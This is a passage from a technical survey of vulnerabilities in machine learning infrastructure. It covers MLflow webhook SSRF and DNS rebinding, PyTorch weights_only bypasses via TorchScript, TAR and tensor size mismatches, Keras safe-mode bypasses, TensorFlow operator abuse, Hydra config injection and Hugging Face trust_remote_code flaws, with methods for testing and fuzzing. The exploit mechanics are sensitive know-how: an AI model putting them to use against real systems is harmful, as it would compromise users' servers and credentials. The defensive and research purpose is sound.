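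The default has since changed. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication for local clusters and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. In 2.59, however, if a developer starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists yet, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication. Tokens never expire, and they cross the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so Ray's developers still tell users to isolate their clusters.

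### The address that MLflow checked only once

MLflow can send webhooks, which are HTTP messages to an address the user chooses, when something happens in the registry, such as the arrival of a new model version. Two flaws in this feature became public in 2026, and the second was in the fix for the first.

The first, CVE-2026-2393, was a simple flaw in which one function accepted a web address from the user without checking it and another sent a request to that address. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), a user with an account could make the server contact machines inside its own network. In a cloud, these include the metadata service, an internal address where a virtual machine can get temporary credentials. The service trusts requests from the machine itself, so a forged request from the MLflow server looks legitimate.

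MLflow's developers then added a function that checks the address. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) describes how CVE-2026-64849 got past it in two ways:

- The server checked the original address but followed redirects without checking them. An acceptable public address could therefore send MLflow on to an internal one.
- The server looked up the host name once for the check and again for the request. An attacker who controlled the DNS record could give a public address the first time and an internal one the second time. This is DNS rebinding again, this time against a server instead of a browser.

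The flaw was in the route that tests a webhook and returns the reply to the caller, so an attacker could read whatever the internal service sent back, including credentials. A sound check has to cover every redirect, and the server must connect to the network address it checked. The fix came in version 3.15.0.

SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes the security firm watchTowr as saying that attacks began within hours of the CVE's assignment. The attackers targeted cloud-hosted servers and stole credentials from metadata services. CISA added the MLflow flaw to its catalog on August 19, two days after Ray's, and gave agencies two weeks to fix it. Ray's deadline was shorter, perhaps because CISA rated the technical impact as total for Ray and partial for MLflow, although it considered the MLflow attack easier to automate.

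MITRE describes the route as unauthenticated and lists every version before 3.15.0 as affected. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the flaw begins with version 3.3.0 and that an attacker needs a valid account if the operator has turned on MLflow's built-in password protection. That protection is off by default, so the attack needed no account on many installations. As with Ray, the damage depended on a default setting as well as a coding mistake.

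### JFrog's survey of similar platforms

The security company JFrog looked for flaws in machine learning platforms more broadly and had reported 22 in 15 projects by November 2024. Its *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) traces several of them through the source code.

| Program | What the attacker starts with | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave, which tracks LLM applications | An ordinary account | The server compared folder names before resolving the parts of a path that lead back up | Reads any file on the server |
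| ZenML Cloud, which manages training pipelines | A view-only account | The server let a user define a role over another organization's server | Full administrator rights |
| Deep Lake, a database for AI | Control of a dataset's name | A function put the name into a shell command | Runs commands |
| Vanna.AI, which turns questions into database queries | The ability to ask a question | The library ran chart-drawing code that a language model had written | Runs code |
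| Mage, a data pipeline tool | The login token of a deleted user | The server accepted a valid token that no longer belonged to anyone | Opens a command line on the server |

These are mostly ordinary web flaws. They involve path traversal, injection and faulty access control, the three types that Wang and colleagues found most often in LLM projects. The consequences are more specific to machine learning. In Weave, one readable file contained users' access keys in plain text, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. The attacker could then add malicious code to stored models, and the code would run on the machines of colleagues who loaded them.

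JFrog blames the immaturity of the field and notes that MLflow had 15 critical CVEs in two years, while Jenkins, an older build automation program, had two. The comparison gives some support to that explanation, but the counts also depend on how hard people looked for flaws. MLflow has attracted bug hunters, and the record for its DNS rebinding flaw came through huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software.

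### From a request parameter to a dangerous call

Taint analysis suits many of these flaws because a web server's sources (the parts of a request) and sinks (calls that open a file, run a command or send a request) are easy to list. In Deep Lake, the path from source to sink has three steps:

1. `ingest_kaggle` receives the name of a dataset from the public repository Kaggle.
2. `download_kaggle_dataset` inserts the name into the text of a command.
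3. `_exec_command` passes that text to Python's `os.system`, which runs it in a shell.

Nothing checks the name along the way, so a taint tool should report this. But Deep Lake is a library, and its caller might be a trusted script. The flaw allows a remote attack only if an application lets outsiders choose the name, and an analyst has to check separately whether one does. JFrog's example is a web application whose users can import any Kaggle dataset.

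The first MLflow flaw is nearly as direct, but MLflow saves a webhook when the user creates it and uses it later, so a tool has to connect the function that stores the address with the one that reads it back. Many tools fail to track data that passes through a database.

The second MLflow flaw is harder to detect because the address passes through a check, `_validate_webhook_url`. If the analyst lists this function among the checks that make data safe, the tool will treat the address as harmless and report nothing. Weave could mislead a tool in the same way. It had its own check and then called a function designed to prevent path traversal, but passed it the file system root as the permitted folder. In both cases, a reviewer has to compare the value the program checked with the value it eventually used.

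### Testing routes and deployed servers

To find missing authentication, a tester lists the server's routes (the addresses and request types it answers) and works out who should be allowed to use each one, because there is no suspicious flow of data to trace. Static analysis can flag routes whose code never calls the login check. It would flag Ray's job interface, although Anyscale would have called the result a false alarm.

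A tester needs to try an access check as well as confirm that it exists. Mage did check tokens on its terminal route, but it marked a token as valid before looking up the user, and it checked the user's role only if it found the user. A deleted user's token therefore skipped the role check, and by default it lasted 30 days from its creation. A tester could find this flaw by trying each route with no credentials, an ordinary account, an account from another organization and a deleted account's token. The account from another organization would also have exposed the ZenML flaw if the tester mixed identifiers from both organizations in one request.

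Some flaws appear only in a running installation with particular settings. Mage's path check did nothing when the server was configured for several projects, and attackers could exploit the MLflow flaw without an account only when password protection was off. The test result for Ray also depended on the browser, and a tester who used only Chrome would have concluded that the header check worked.

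A tester can check for forged requests by giving a server the address of a machine they control and seeing whether the server contacts it. A redirect from that machine to a harmless stand-in for an internal service would have revealed the second MLflow flaw. Operators also need to test whether outsiders can reach their servers. After the first attacks on Ray, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a user's clusters are exposed.

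Fuzzing for memory errors would have missed all of these flaws, even with a sanitizer and perfect coverage. When Ray accepted a job from a malicious page, or MLflow fetched credentials from a metadata service, the program made only valid memory accesses and returned a normal reply. A fuzzer could help if it used a different test oracle, such as a rule that a request without credentials may never start a process, or that the server may never connect to an internal address. It would also need a test environment with redirects and changing DNS records, because altering the bytes of a request does not produce them.

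## The PyTorch model loader and its weights_only setting

PyTorch users mostly use the function `torch.load` to load model files from a registry or public hub. An attacker who controls such a file only needs the victim to load it.

Most PyTorch files use pickle, which can run arbitrary code when a file is loaded, so for years loading one meant trusting its author. PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` setting to change that. It blocks the obvious attack and has been the default since January 2025, but researchers have bypassed it at least twice. Both times the weakness was in code around the setting's list of permitted functions, not in the list itself.

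### Pickle as a stack machine

A pickle is a list of instructions for a simple machine with a stack, a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top. When the instructions end, the value on top is the result.

Suppose a program saves the dictionary `{"z": 3+4j}`, which stores a complex number under the label z (Python writes the imaginary unit as j). Pickle has no instruction for complex numbers, so the file contains a call to Python's `complex` function with the arguments 3 and 4. The table omits the format version at the start and the instructions that save values for reuse.

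| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
| `EMPTY_DICT` | Adds an empty dictionary | `{}` |
| `BINUNICODE` | Adds the text "z" | `{}`, `"z"` |
| `GLOBAL` | Finds the function `complex` by name and adds it | `{}`, `"z"`, `complex` |
| `BINFLOAT` | Adds the number 3 | `{}`, `"z"`, `complex`, `3.0` |
| `BINFLOAT` | Adds the number 4 | `{}`, `"z"`, `complex`, `3.0`, `4.0` |
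| `TUPLE2` | Joins the top two values into a pair | `{}`, `"z"`, `complex`, `(3.0, 4.0)` |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with the pair as its arguments | `{}`, `"z"`, `3+4j` |
| `SETITEM` | Stores the top value in the dictionary under the label | `{"z": 3+4j}` |
| `STOP` | Returns the top value | (empty) |

The danger comes from `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE`. Python's standard unpickler, the program that carries out the instructions, imports whatever function `GLOBAL` names from any installed module. `REDUCE` then calls it with arguments from the file. An attacker can replace `complex` in the example with a function that runs shell commands. The attack doesn't depend on a bug, because pickle is designed to work this way.

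PyTorch needs the two instructions to rebuild tensors, so it can't simply drop them. Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive by default, with a layout described in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The pickle is one entry, and the raw numbers are in other entries, one for each storage (a block of memory used by one or more tensors). For each tensor, the pickle refers to a storage, with its element type and number of elements, and calls a PyTorch function that builds a tensor of the right shape using that storage.

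*DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickled models, divides loading into three stages. The loader locates the pickle, an interpreter executes it, and the resulting objects form the model. The `weights_only` setting replaces only the interpreter, so an attacker can still look for weaknesses in the stages before and after it.

### What the restricted unpickler allows

With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch uses its own unpickler. The 2.6.0 version, in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, accepts 34 kinds of instruction and handles the risky ones more strictly than Python does:

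- `GLOBAL` imports nothing. It looks the name up in a list of permitted functions and classes, and the load fails if the name is missing.
- `REDUCE` checks again that the function it is about to call is permitted.
- Instructions that create an object or fill in its internal state work only for permitted classes.
- References to data outside the pickle may only point to storages.

The list contains tensor and storage classes, element types, about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors, and a few simple Python types. These simple types include `complex`, so the example above would still load. Users can add names to the list, but never from `os`, `sys` or two related modules.

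PyTorch added the setting in version 1.13, in 2022. It was off by default, although an environment variable could force it on for a whole program, according to the commit message, *Add weights_only option to torch.load*. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and changed it in 2.6. In the announcement, *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited an attack at ByteDance, where an intern had disrupted training on a large cluster by putting malicious code into model checkpoints.

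Some models don't work with `weights_only` turned on. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 repositories with pickled models and checked the functions those models call against PyTorch's default list of allowed functions. In 219 of the repositories (15.4%), at least one model called something the list excludes. Together, these 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Their users must approve extra names or turn the setting off, and some library maintainers have turned it off in their own code to keep old models working. Using a recent version of PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee that a program loads models safely. Testers also have to check each call to `torch.load`, and PyTorch's TorchFix tool can find the calls that don't set `weights_only` explicitly.

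### Two accounts of CVE-2025-32434

In April 2025, the public learned that a file could run code even with weights_only on. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0, which was already available, contained the fix. The original advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery but doesn't explain how the attack worked, and two different explanations followed.

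Zhou and Song (2025) of Alibaba Cloud presented *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* at the DEF CON conference in August. They describe an attack through TorchScript, a format that stores a model together with its program so the model can run without Python. They noticed that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files even with `weights_only=True`. They then found several vulnerabilities in the engine that runs these programs and achieved remote code execution. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a third-party summary of their talk at another conference, adds that TorchScript has more than 2,000 built-in operators, including some that read and write files.

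Alexander Lent gave the other explanation in December 2025, in a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report in Red Hat's tracker. According to Lent, PyTorch had no safe way to load its old TAR format, and it loaded these files unsafely even when the user had asked for safe loading. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) also describes an attack with a malicious TAR file.

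PyTorch's source code shows that both paths existed. The table compares code from before version 2.6 with code from 2.6.0, both with `weights_only=True`.

| Kind of file | How `torch.load` recognizes it | Before 2.6 | 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchScript archive | A ZIP with an entry called `constants.pkl` | Passes it to `torch.jit.load` and ignores the setting | Refuses it |
| Ordinary checkpoint | Any other ZIP | Uses the restricted unpickler | Uses the restricted unpickler |
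| Old TAR format | Not a ZIP, but opens as a TAR | Unpacks parts of it to disk and uses the restricted unpickler on them | Refuses it |
| Older single-file format | Anything else | Uses the restricted unpickler | Uses the restricted unpickler |

The TorchScript path is the clearer failure, since a different loader handled the file and the restricted unpickler never read it. Lent's account of the TAR path is a little too broad, because the restricted unpickler still read the pickles in a TAR file and kept them from calling arbitrary functions. But the loader first unpacked parts of the archive to disk without checking them, and a list of permitted functions has no effect on that step.

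The fixing commit supports the TAR account. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists commit 8d4b8a92, which Lent also names. Fedora's *CVE 2025 32434 ported.patch* adapts that commit to PyTorch 2.5.1. It adds a check that refuses TAR files when the setting is on, and changes a test that had expected an old TAR file to load with the setting on. Nothing in the patch concerns TorchScript. A separate change, titled "Prevent torch.jit.load path in torch.load when weights_only=True", made the loader refuse TorchScript archives.

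Most likely, PyTorch's developers closed both paths in 2.6.0 and the public records link to only one of the changes. Zhou and Song are the better authority on the attack they carried out. Lent cites the commit, and Snyk's staff may have worked from it too, which would explain why both describe the TAR format.

Applying only the linked commit to 2.5.1, as Fedora's patch does, blocks TAR files but leaves the TorchScript path open. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who could not upgrade had tried to port ten changes from 2.6.0 but got a series of test errors. Someone replied that the CVE matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do anyway.

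### Wrong types and wrong sizes in CVE-2026-24747

Zhou is also credited with finding a flaw that became public on January 27, 2026. This time the malicious file is an ordinary checkpoint, which the restricted unpickler does read. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the severity 8.8 and lists two faults.

One fault concerns `SETITEM`, the instruction that filled the dictionary in the example, and its variant `SETITEMS`, which stores several values at once. Python uses the same notation, `x[k] = v`, for storing a value in a dictionary and for changing part of a tensor. The restricted unpickler in 2.6.0 ran this statement without checking the type of `x`. If `x` was a tensor, the statement called native code that wrote to the tensor's memory. `APPEND`, the similar instruction for lists, rejected anything that was not a list.

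The other fault is a mismatch between the number of elements the pickle declares for a storage and the length of the archive entry that holds the actual numbers. Suppose the pickle declares a million numbers of 4 bytes each and the entry contains only ten. The tensor then has a declared size of 4,000,000 bytes, of which only 40 came from the file. Before version 2.6, the Python part of the loader multiplied the declared count by the element size and passed the result to native code without comparing it with the length of the entry. If the program allocates memory for the real data but uses the declared size, reading the later elements returns whatever is stored beyond the buffer, and writing to them overwrites it.

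The advisory doesn't explain how the faults combine. `SETITEM` lets a file write to a tensor during loading, and the size mismatch makes the tensor extend past its own memory. Together, they could let a file write outside that memory even if every function it calls is on the permitted list.

Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 pytorch* (2026), Lent could not tell whether the patch attached to the CVE listing fixed it and thought the patch seemed unrelated. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* names a fixing commit but lists two Debian releases, which contain PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as unpatched. Debian calls the flaw a minor issue despite its score of 8.8, perhaps because Debian's maintainers assume, as PyTorch's do, that users load only files they trust.

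### Cato's report and the later advisories

In April 2026, the security company Cato Networks published what looks like the same size mismatch. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, describes a file that declares a large tensor but contains very little data, so that the tensor can read and write far outside its buffer. Cato reported this on December 23, 2025, and the report was closed as out of scope on January 29, two days after CVE-2026-24747 became public. Cherny gives no CVE number or affected version for the PyTorch flaw, so it isn't certain that 2.10.0 fixes it. Cherny explains the overflow but not how an attacker would use it to achieve the full compromise in the title, and recommends loading models in a sandbox and preferring Safetensors, a format that stores only data.

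PyTorch's developers may have closed the report because they had already documented the setting's limits in October 2025. The setting doesn't protect against denial of service, and memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also load without error but produce a tensor that causes problems later, for instance if a program uses its values as positions in a sparse tensor and some are out of range. PyTorch now always checks the positions in a checkpoint's sparse tensors when the setting is on, according to PyTorch's *torch.load*. On the same page, the developers tell users never to load data from an untrusted source, and they make no exception for `weights_only=True`.

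The later advisories concern other loaders, and several are about PT2, a newer archive format for exported models. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-4538* (2026) describes a deserialization flaw in the PT2 loader of PyTorch 2.10.0. The flaw has a severity of 5.3, and an attacker can exploit it only from a local environment. Someone had reported it to the project through a proposed code change, but the project had not responded when the record was published.

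Debian also lists four newer flaws that it has not fixed in its packages. Two are in the code that parses PT2 files, one is in the function `load_compiled_function`, and one is a command injection in a loader for packages of compiled models. `weights_only` is an argument of `torch.load`, so a program that calls one of these other loaders can't rely on it for protection.

### Listing the loading paths with static analysis

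A list of permitted names controls which functions a pickle may call, but not which loader receives the file or what native code does with the numbers inside it. A tester has to examine both separately.

To list the loading paths, a tester starts at `torch.load` and records every call that reads, unpacks or interprets the file, along with the conditions that lead to it. The table of file formats above was compiled by hand this way. The tester then checks how the user's `weights_only` setting affects each path.

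A static analysis rule for `weights_only` needs to check whether any path leads to a different loader while the setting is true. A rule that checked only whether `torch.load` read the setting before calling `torch.jit.load` would have missed the TorchScript flaw, because the old code did read it early on, but only to reject a contradictory combination of arguments. Path-sensitive analysis of that code would have found that the call to `torch.jit.load` was still reachable.

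The better rule would have missed the problem in the TAR path, because that path did use the restricted unpickler. To find it, the tester also needs to list side effects, such as writing files, starting processes or importing modules, and check whether any of them can happen while weights_only is on. That list would include the calls that unpack the TAR archive.

For the native code, taint analysis can follow element counts, shapes and offsets from the file to the functions that allocate memory or calculate addresses. The code must compare each of these values with the actual amount of data before it reaches those functions. The analysis has to continue from Python into C++, as Yang and colleagues' PHOENIX does, or assume that every native function uses its arguments without checking them.

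Comparing similar pieces of code is simpler and would have revealed the `SETITEM` fault. The restricted unpickler's branches for `APPEND` and `SETITEM` are a few lines apart, and only the `APPEND` branch has a type check. The check on references to storages in the same file is also faulty. According to its error message, a reference must be a tuple (a fixed group of values) or an integer, but a double negative makes the check reject integers and accept wrong types. The mistake looks harmless because an assertion in the main loader normally stops anything that isn't a tuple. A unit test with one value of each type would have caught it.

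PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the names in a checkpoint that aren't permitted, without executing the pickle. It can miss types that the pickle creates while loading, such as NumPy's element types. It also checks only names, so an empty result doesn't show that the declared sizes are correct.

### Fuzzing the restricted unpickler

Random bytes are a poor test of the restricted unpickler. Only 34 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions it accepts, and most of those fail unless suitable values are already on the stack. Changing bytes inside a finished checkpoint has a further problem, because the ZIP archive contains checksums that may no longer match. A useful fuzzer has to generate the instructions itself and then build a valid archive around them:

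1. The tester compiles PyTorch's native code with AddressSanitizer and coverage counters, as Yegorov and colleagues did for Sydr-Fuzz.
2. The generator keeps its own copy of the stack and records the type of each value. It chooses only instructions for which the stack holds enough values.
3. Some of the time, it deliberately supplies the wrong type. It might apply `SETITEM` to a list, a set, a number or a tensor instead of a dictionary.
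4. It changes the declared sizes independently of the stored data, with values such as zero, one too many and extremely large numbers.
5. After each successful load, the test program reads the first and last elements of every tensor and makes a copy of it.
6. The tester repeats the run with other loading options. With `mmap=True`, for example, PyTorch maps the file into memory and creates the storages with different code.

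The fifth step matters because a tensor that is too large for its storage may load without touching any memory that AddressSanitizer guards. If the test program discarded the result immediately, it could miss the size mismatch.

The test oracle should treat an `UnpicklingError` as a sign that the unpickler probably refused a file correctly, and a sanitizer report as a bug. Other exceptions are harder to judge. If `SETITEM` reaches a plain number, Python raises a type error, which does no harm beyond stopping the load. But the same missing check lets the instruction write to a tensor, so a tester who ignored all ordinary exceptions would miss a useful clue.

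The wrong-type fault in CVE-2026-24747 takes only a few instructions to trigger, so a generator like this should find it quickly. This is a guess, because neither the advisory nor Cherny's post explains how the researchers found their flaws.

Sydr-Fuzz could find crashes in `torch.jit.load`, but a memory-error oracle isn't enough for the TorchScript path because a TorchScript program can write a file without crashing or violating any memory rule. The tester would need at least one starting file in each format that `torch.load` recognizes, and a rule that loading with `weights_only=True` must never start a process or change a file outside the test's temporary folder. The operating system has to monitor these actions because TorchScript's operators run in native code, where Python's audit hooks would miss many of them.

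## Keras and TensorFlow model files and the scanners that check them

Loading a pickle can run code because a pickle contains instructions to call functions. Keras and TensorFlow mostly store models as data. A `.keras` file, for example, is a ZIP archive with the model's weights and a JSON description of its layers. Reading the JSON runs no code, but the loader then uses names in the file to decide which Python objects to create. The file's author may therefore be able to choose from all the Python software on the victim's machine.

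### CVE-2025-1550 and Keras safe mode

Suppose a file describes a layer of the class `Dense` from the module `keras.layers`, with 64 outputs. Keras rebuilds the layer roughly as follows:

1. It imports the module that the file names.
2. It looks up the class name in that module.
3. It creates the layer with the settings in the file.
4. It connects the layer to the rest of the model.

Python programs can look up and call a function in the same way as a class. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found that Keras barely checked what it had looked up. If the name in the model file belonged to an ordinary function, Keras accepted the function as a layer and called it during loading. An attacker could name a standard Python function that starts other programs and supply its arguments through the connections between layers.

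Attackers could exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-1550, even with Keras's safe mode on, which is the default. Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode to block the custom Python code that Lambda layers can store in a model file. But a file that exploits the flaw doesn't need stored code, because it can use the name of a function already on the victim's machine.

Keras 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own, but model files could still use functions inside Keras. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name, and one of Keras's internal utilities changes global settings, including safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues built a file that turned safe mode off during loading and then ran code. After the next fix, Keras accepted only the types of object it is meant to save and blocked several utilities by name.

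Many users were slow to install even the first fix. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but the second and third most downloaded, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads, dated from 2023.

### Four kinds of model format

Digregorio and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano compared the formats of five widely used frameworks. They asked whether each format describes the model as data or stores program objects (code), and whether it contains the complete model or only the weights.

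| Framework | Can run arbitrary code by design | Offers some protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.keras` with safe mode off, older HDF5 files (data with embedded code, complete) | `.keras` with safe mode on (data, complete); weights file (data, weights only) |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel (data, complete) | Training checkpoint (data, weights only) |
| PyTorch | Pickle with `weights_only` off (code, complete) | Pickle with `weights_only` on (code, weights only) |
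| scikit-learn | Pickle and two related formats (code, complete) | Skops and ONNX (data, complete) |
| XGBoost | Pickle (code, complete) | JSON (data, complete except for some training settings) |

The safety of a model file depends more on how much its format can express than on whether the format counts as data or code. SavedModel is a data format, yet TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted one is insecure. PyTorch's restricted loader reads pickles, a code format, but blocks most functions. ONNX permits only a limited set of operators, which makes attacks harder but also makes the format less useful for further training. Weights-only files can express even less, but the user has to get the code for the model's architecture elsewhere, possibly from the same untrusted source.

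Two of the mechanisms, Keras's safe mode and Skops (a format Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models), restore complete model objects and are advertised as secure. The researchers read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run code during loading.

| Flaw | Root cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted ordinary functions as layers | A list of trusted modules |
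| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 and CVE-2025-8747 | A file could call Keras's own utilities | A check on the type of each named object |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | The loader ignored safe mode for older HDF5 files | Safe mode covers them too |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | The loader checked the class a file named, but not which of its attributes the file used | The user sees and approves the attribute |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | The loader checked a function's full name but used only the last part | The module must be the expected one |
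| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | A tool for writing model descriptions switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not a ZIP | The user must allow pickles explicitly |

CVE-2025-9905 and CVE-2025-54886 resemble the TorchScript flaw in `torch.load`, where a second loader handled the file without receiving the protective setting. The same path-by-path analysis would have found the HDF5 flaw, because the main function never passed the setting to the older loader. The two other Skops flaws are harder for a tool to find because a check existed but did not cover the value the program used, as with MLflow's webhooks.

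### The argument that models are code

Google's security team, like the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch, regards models as programs. It marked the HDF5 report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. It wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and conceded that safe mode was perhaps a poor name. The Keras developers disagreed when the researchers contacted them directly, and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. Google then issued a CVE number for it.

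Digregorio and colleagues agree that models are code, but they object to calling a mode "safe" or "secure" when the maintainers don't rely on it. They recommend that developers describe such settings as hardening against known attacks and require users to enable insecure older formats explicitly.

To see how people understand these labels, the researchers surveyed 62 people recruited through social media and professional contacts, without telling them that the subject was security. They analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, of whom 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and 9 in cybersecurity. Participants saw short loading scripts that differed in one setting and rated how comfortable they would feel running each on a shared model.

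| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant. Of the 53, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans files, such as Hugging Face.

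Some of this extra comfort is justified, because safe mode blocks an easy attack. Worryingly, though, with safe mode on, only 4 of the 9 cybersecurity specialists and 4 of the other 44 participants were still concerned about code execution. The sample was small and not representative, and the study recorded what people said, not what they do with real files. But the maintainers' position works only if users know that a model can run code, and most of these participants did not expect that with safe mode on.

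### TensorAbuse and legitimate TensorFlow operators

A TensorFlow model can be unsafe even if the loader creates only genuine layers and operators. A SavedModel stores a graph of operators, and some TensorFlow operators read training data from disk, write files or send messages over a network. If the graph contains such an operator, TensorFlow runs it along with the rest of the model, using whatever file name or address the model's author chose.

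Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, call the misuse of these operators TensorAbuse. They identified 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that persist in a saved model, and used language models to sort them by what they can do. They combined 20 of these functions into attacks that ran during inference and leaked a file, revealed the victim's network address, ran code and gave the attacker a shell. The checks they tried at Hugging Face, at TensorFlow Hub and in the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

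TensorFlow's developers can't simply remove these operators, because ordinary models use some of them to prepare data. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a proposal by Zhu and colleagues that scanners look for risky operators in the graph and inspect their arguments. For example, a path inside the model's own folder is probably harmless, but a path to the user's private keys is not.

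The problem also affects Keras, because its TFSMLayer layer loads a separate SavedModel. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that this bypassed safe mode. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it.

### Configuration files in NVIDIA and Hugging Face libraries

Some libraries that build models from configuration files had the same weakness. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, a library from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025. All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes a name and arguments from a configuration and calls whatever has that name. The libraries' developers used it to create instances of model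 classes, but it accepts any function.

Uni2TS and FlexTok store their weights in the data-only Safetensors format, but this didn't help because the dangerous name was in the accompanying configuration or in the file's metadata. All three libraries now have fixes. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. However, it found that models on Hugging Face use more than 100 Python libraries, and nearly 50 of these use Hydra in some way, so the others in that group may deserve the same check.

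The fixes also show how to write such a check. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names but warn users not to rely on it alone. A Python function can have several names, because modules import one another, so the list can miss some. NeMo's fix first compares the name with a list of trusted packages, then looks up the object and checks which class or module it really belongs to. This second check rejects any alias for a dangerous function that may have passed the first.

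Hugging Face's Transformers and Diffusers libraries have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether Python code published with a model may run. It is off by default. Several flaws in 2026 involved this setting, and in each, the check didn't match the later action.

| Flaw | What the library checked | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | A public field in the configuration | Used a private field that served the same purpose |
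| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | The user's setting | Used a setting from the model's own configuration in a nested load |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | A configuration file from one download request | Used the file from a second request, which could be different |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | The user's consent before running code | Had already saved the code to disk |

CVE-2026-4372 is the best documented vulnerability. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that Transformers copied every field of a downloaded configuration into an internal object, including private fields meant to be set only by the library. One of these fields selected the code for a model's attention layers. If its value had the form of a Hugging Face repository name, the library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it. Transformers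 removed the private field when saving a configuration, but not when reading one.

The researchers found the flaw through manual taint analysis, tracing data from the downloaded file to the places where it affects the program. An automatic tool would have to detect that a loop that copies all fields can also set the private ones.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security says the vulnerable code first appeared in 4.56.0 and ran only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. Users downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times before the fix but `kernels` only about 1.7 million times, so the smaller number is a better indication of exposure. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

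CVE-2026-5241 let a model's author override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting. According to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, an image-matching model could include its own value for the setting, and Transformers 5.2.0 used that value when it loaded a second model inside the first.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three CVEs that the security firm Zafran found in Diffusers. To exploit the one in the table, an attacker had to change the configuration between the two requests, a window of about 0.3 seconds. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code, which closed all the variants Zafran had found.

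CVE-2026-80047 is milder. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) says Transformers still asked before running the code, but the file stayed on disk even if the user refused, and a later, trusted load might use it. Hugging Face had not released a patch when the note came out on September 1.

### Static scanners

Because loaders keep having such flaws, model hubs and users also check files with static scanners before loading them. Trail of Bits' Fickling works out which functions a pickle would import and compares them with a list of trusted machine learning libraries. Protect AI's ModelScan supports more formats and looks for known unsafe functions and operators. Hugging Face combines a pickle scanner and a general virus scanner with services from Protect AI, JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal, and displays the most severe verdict.

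Digregorio and colleagues uploaded exploits for their six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished checking the sixth. The two labeled "Safe" were in a format that none of the scanners supported, so the label meant only that nobody had found a problem. Hugging Face also labeled two harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, although the layer did nothing.

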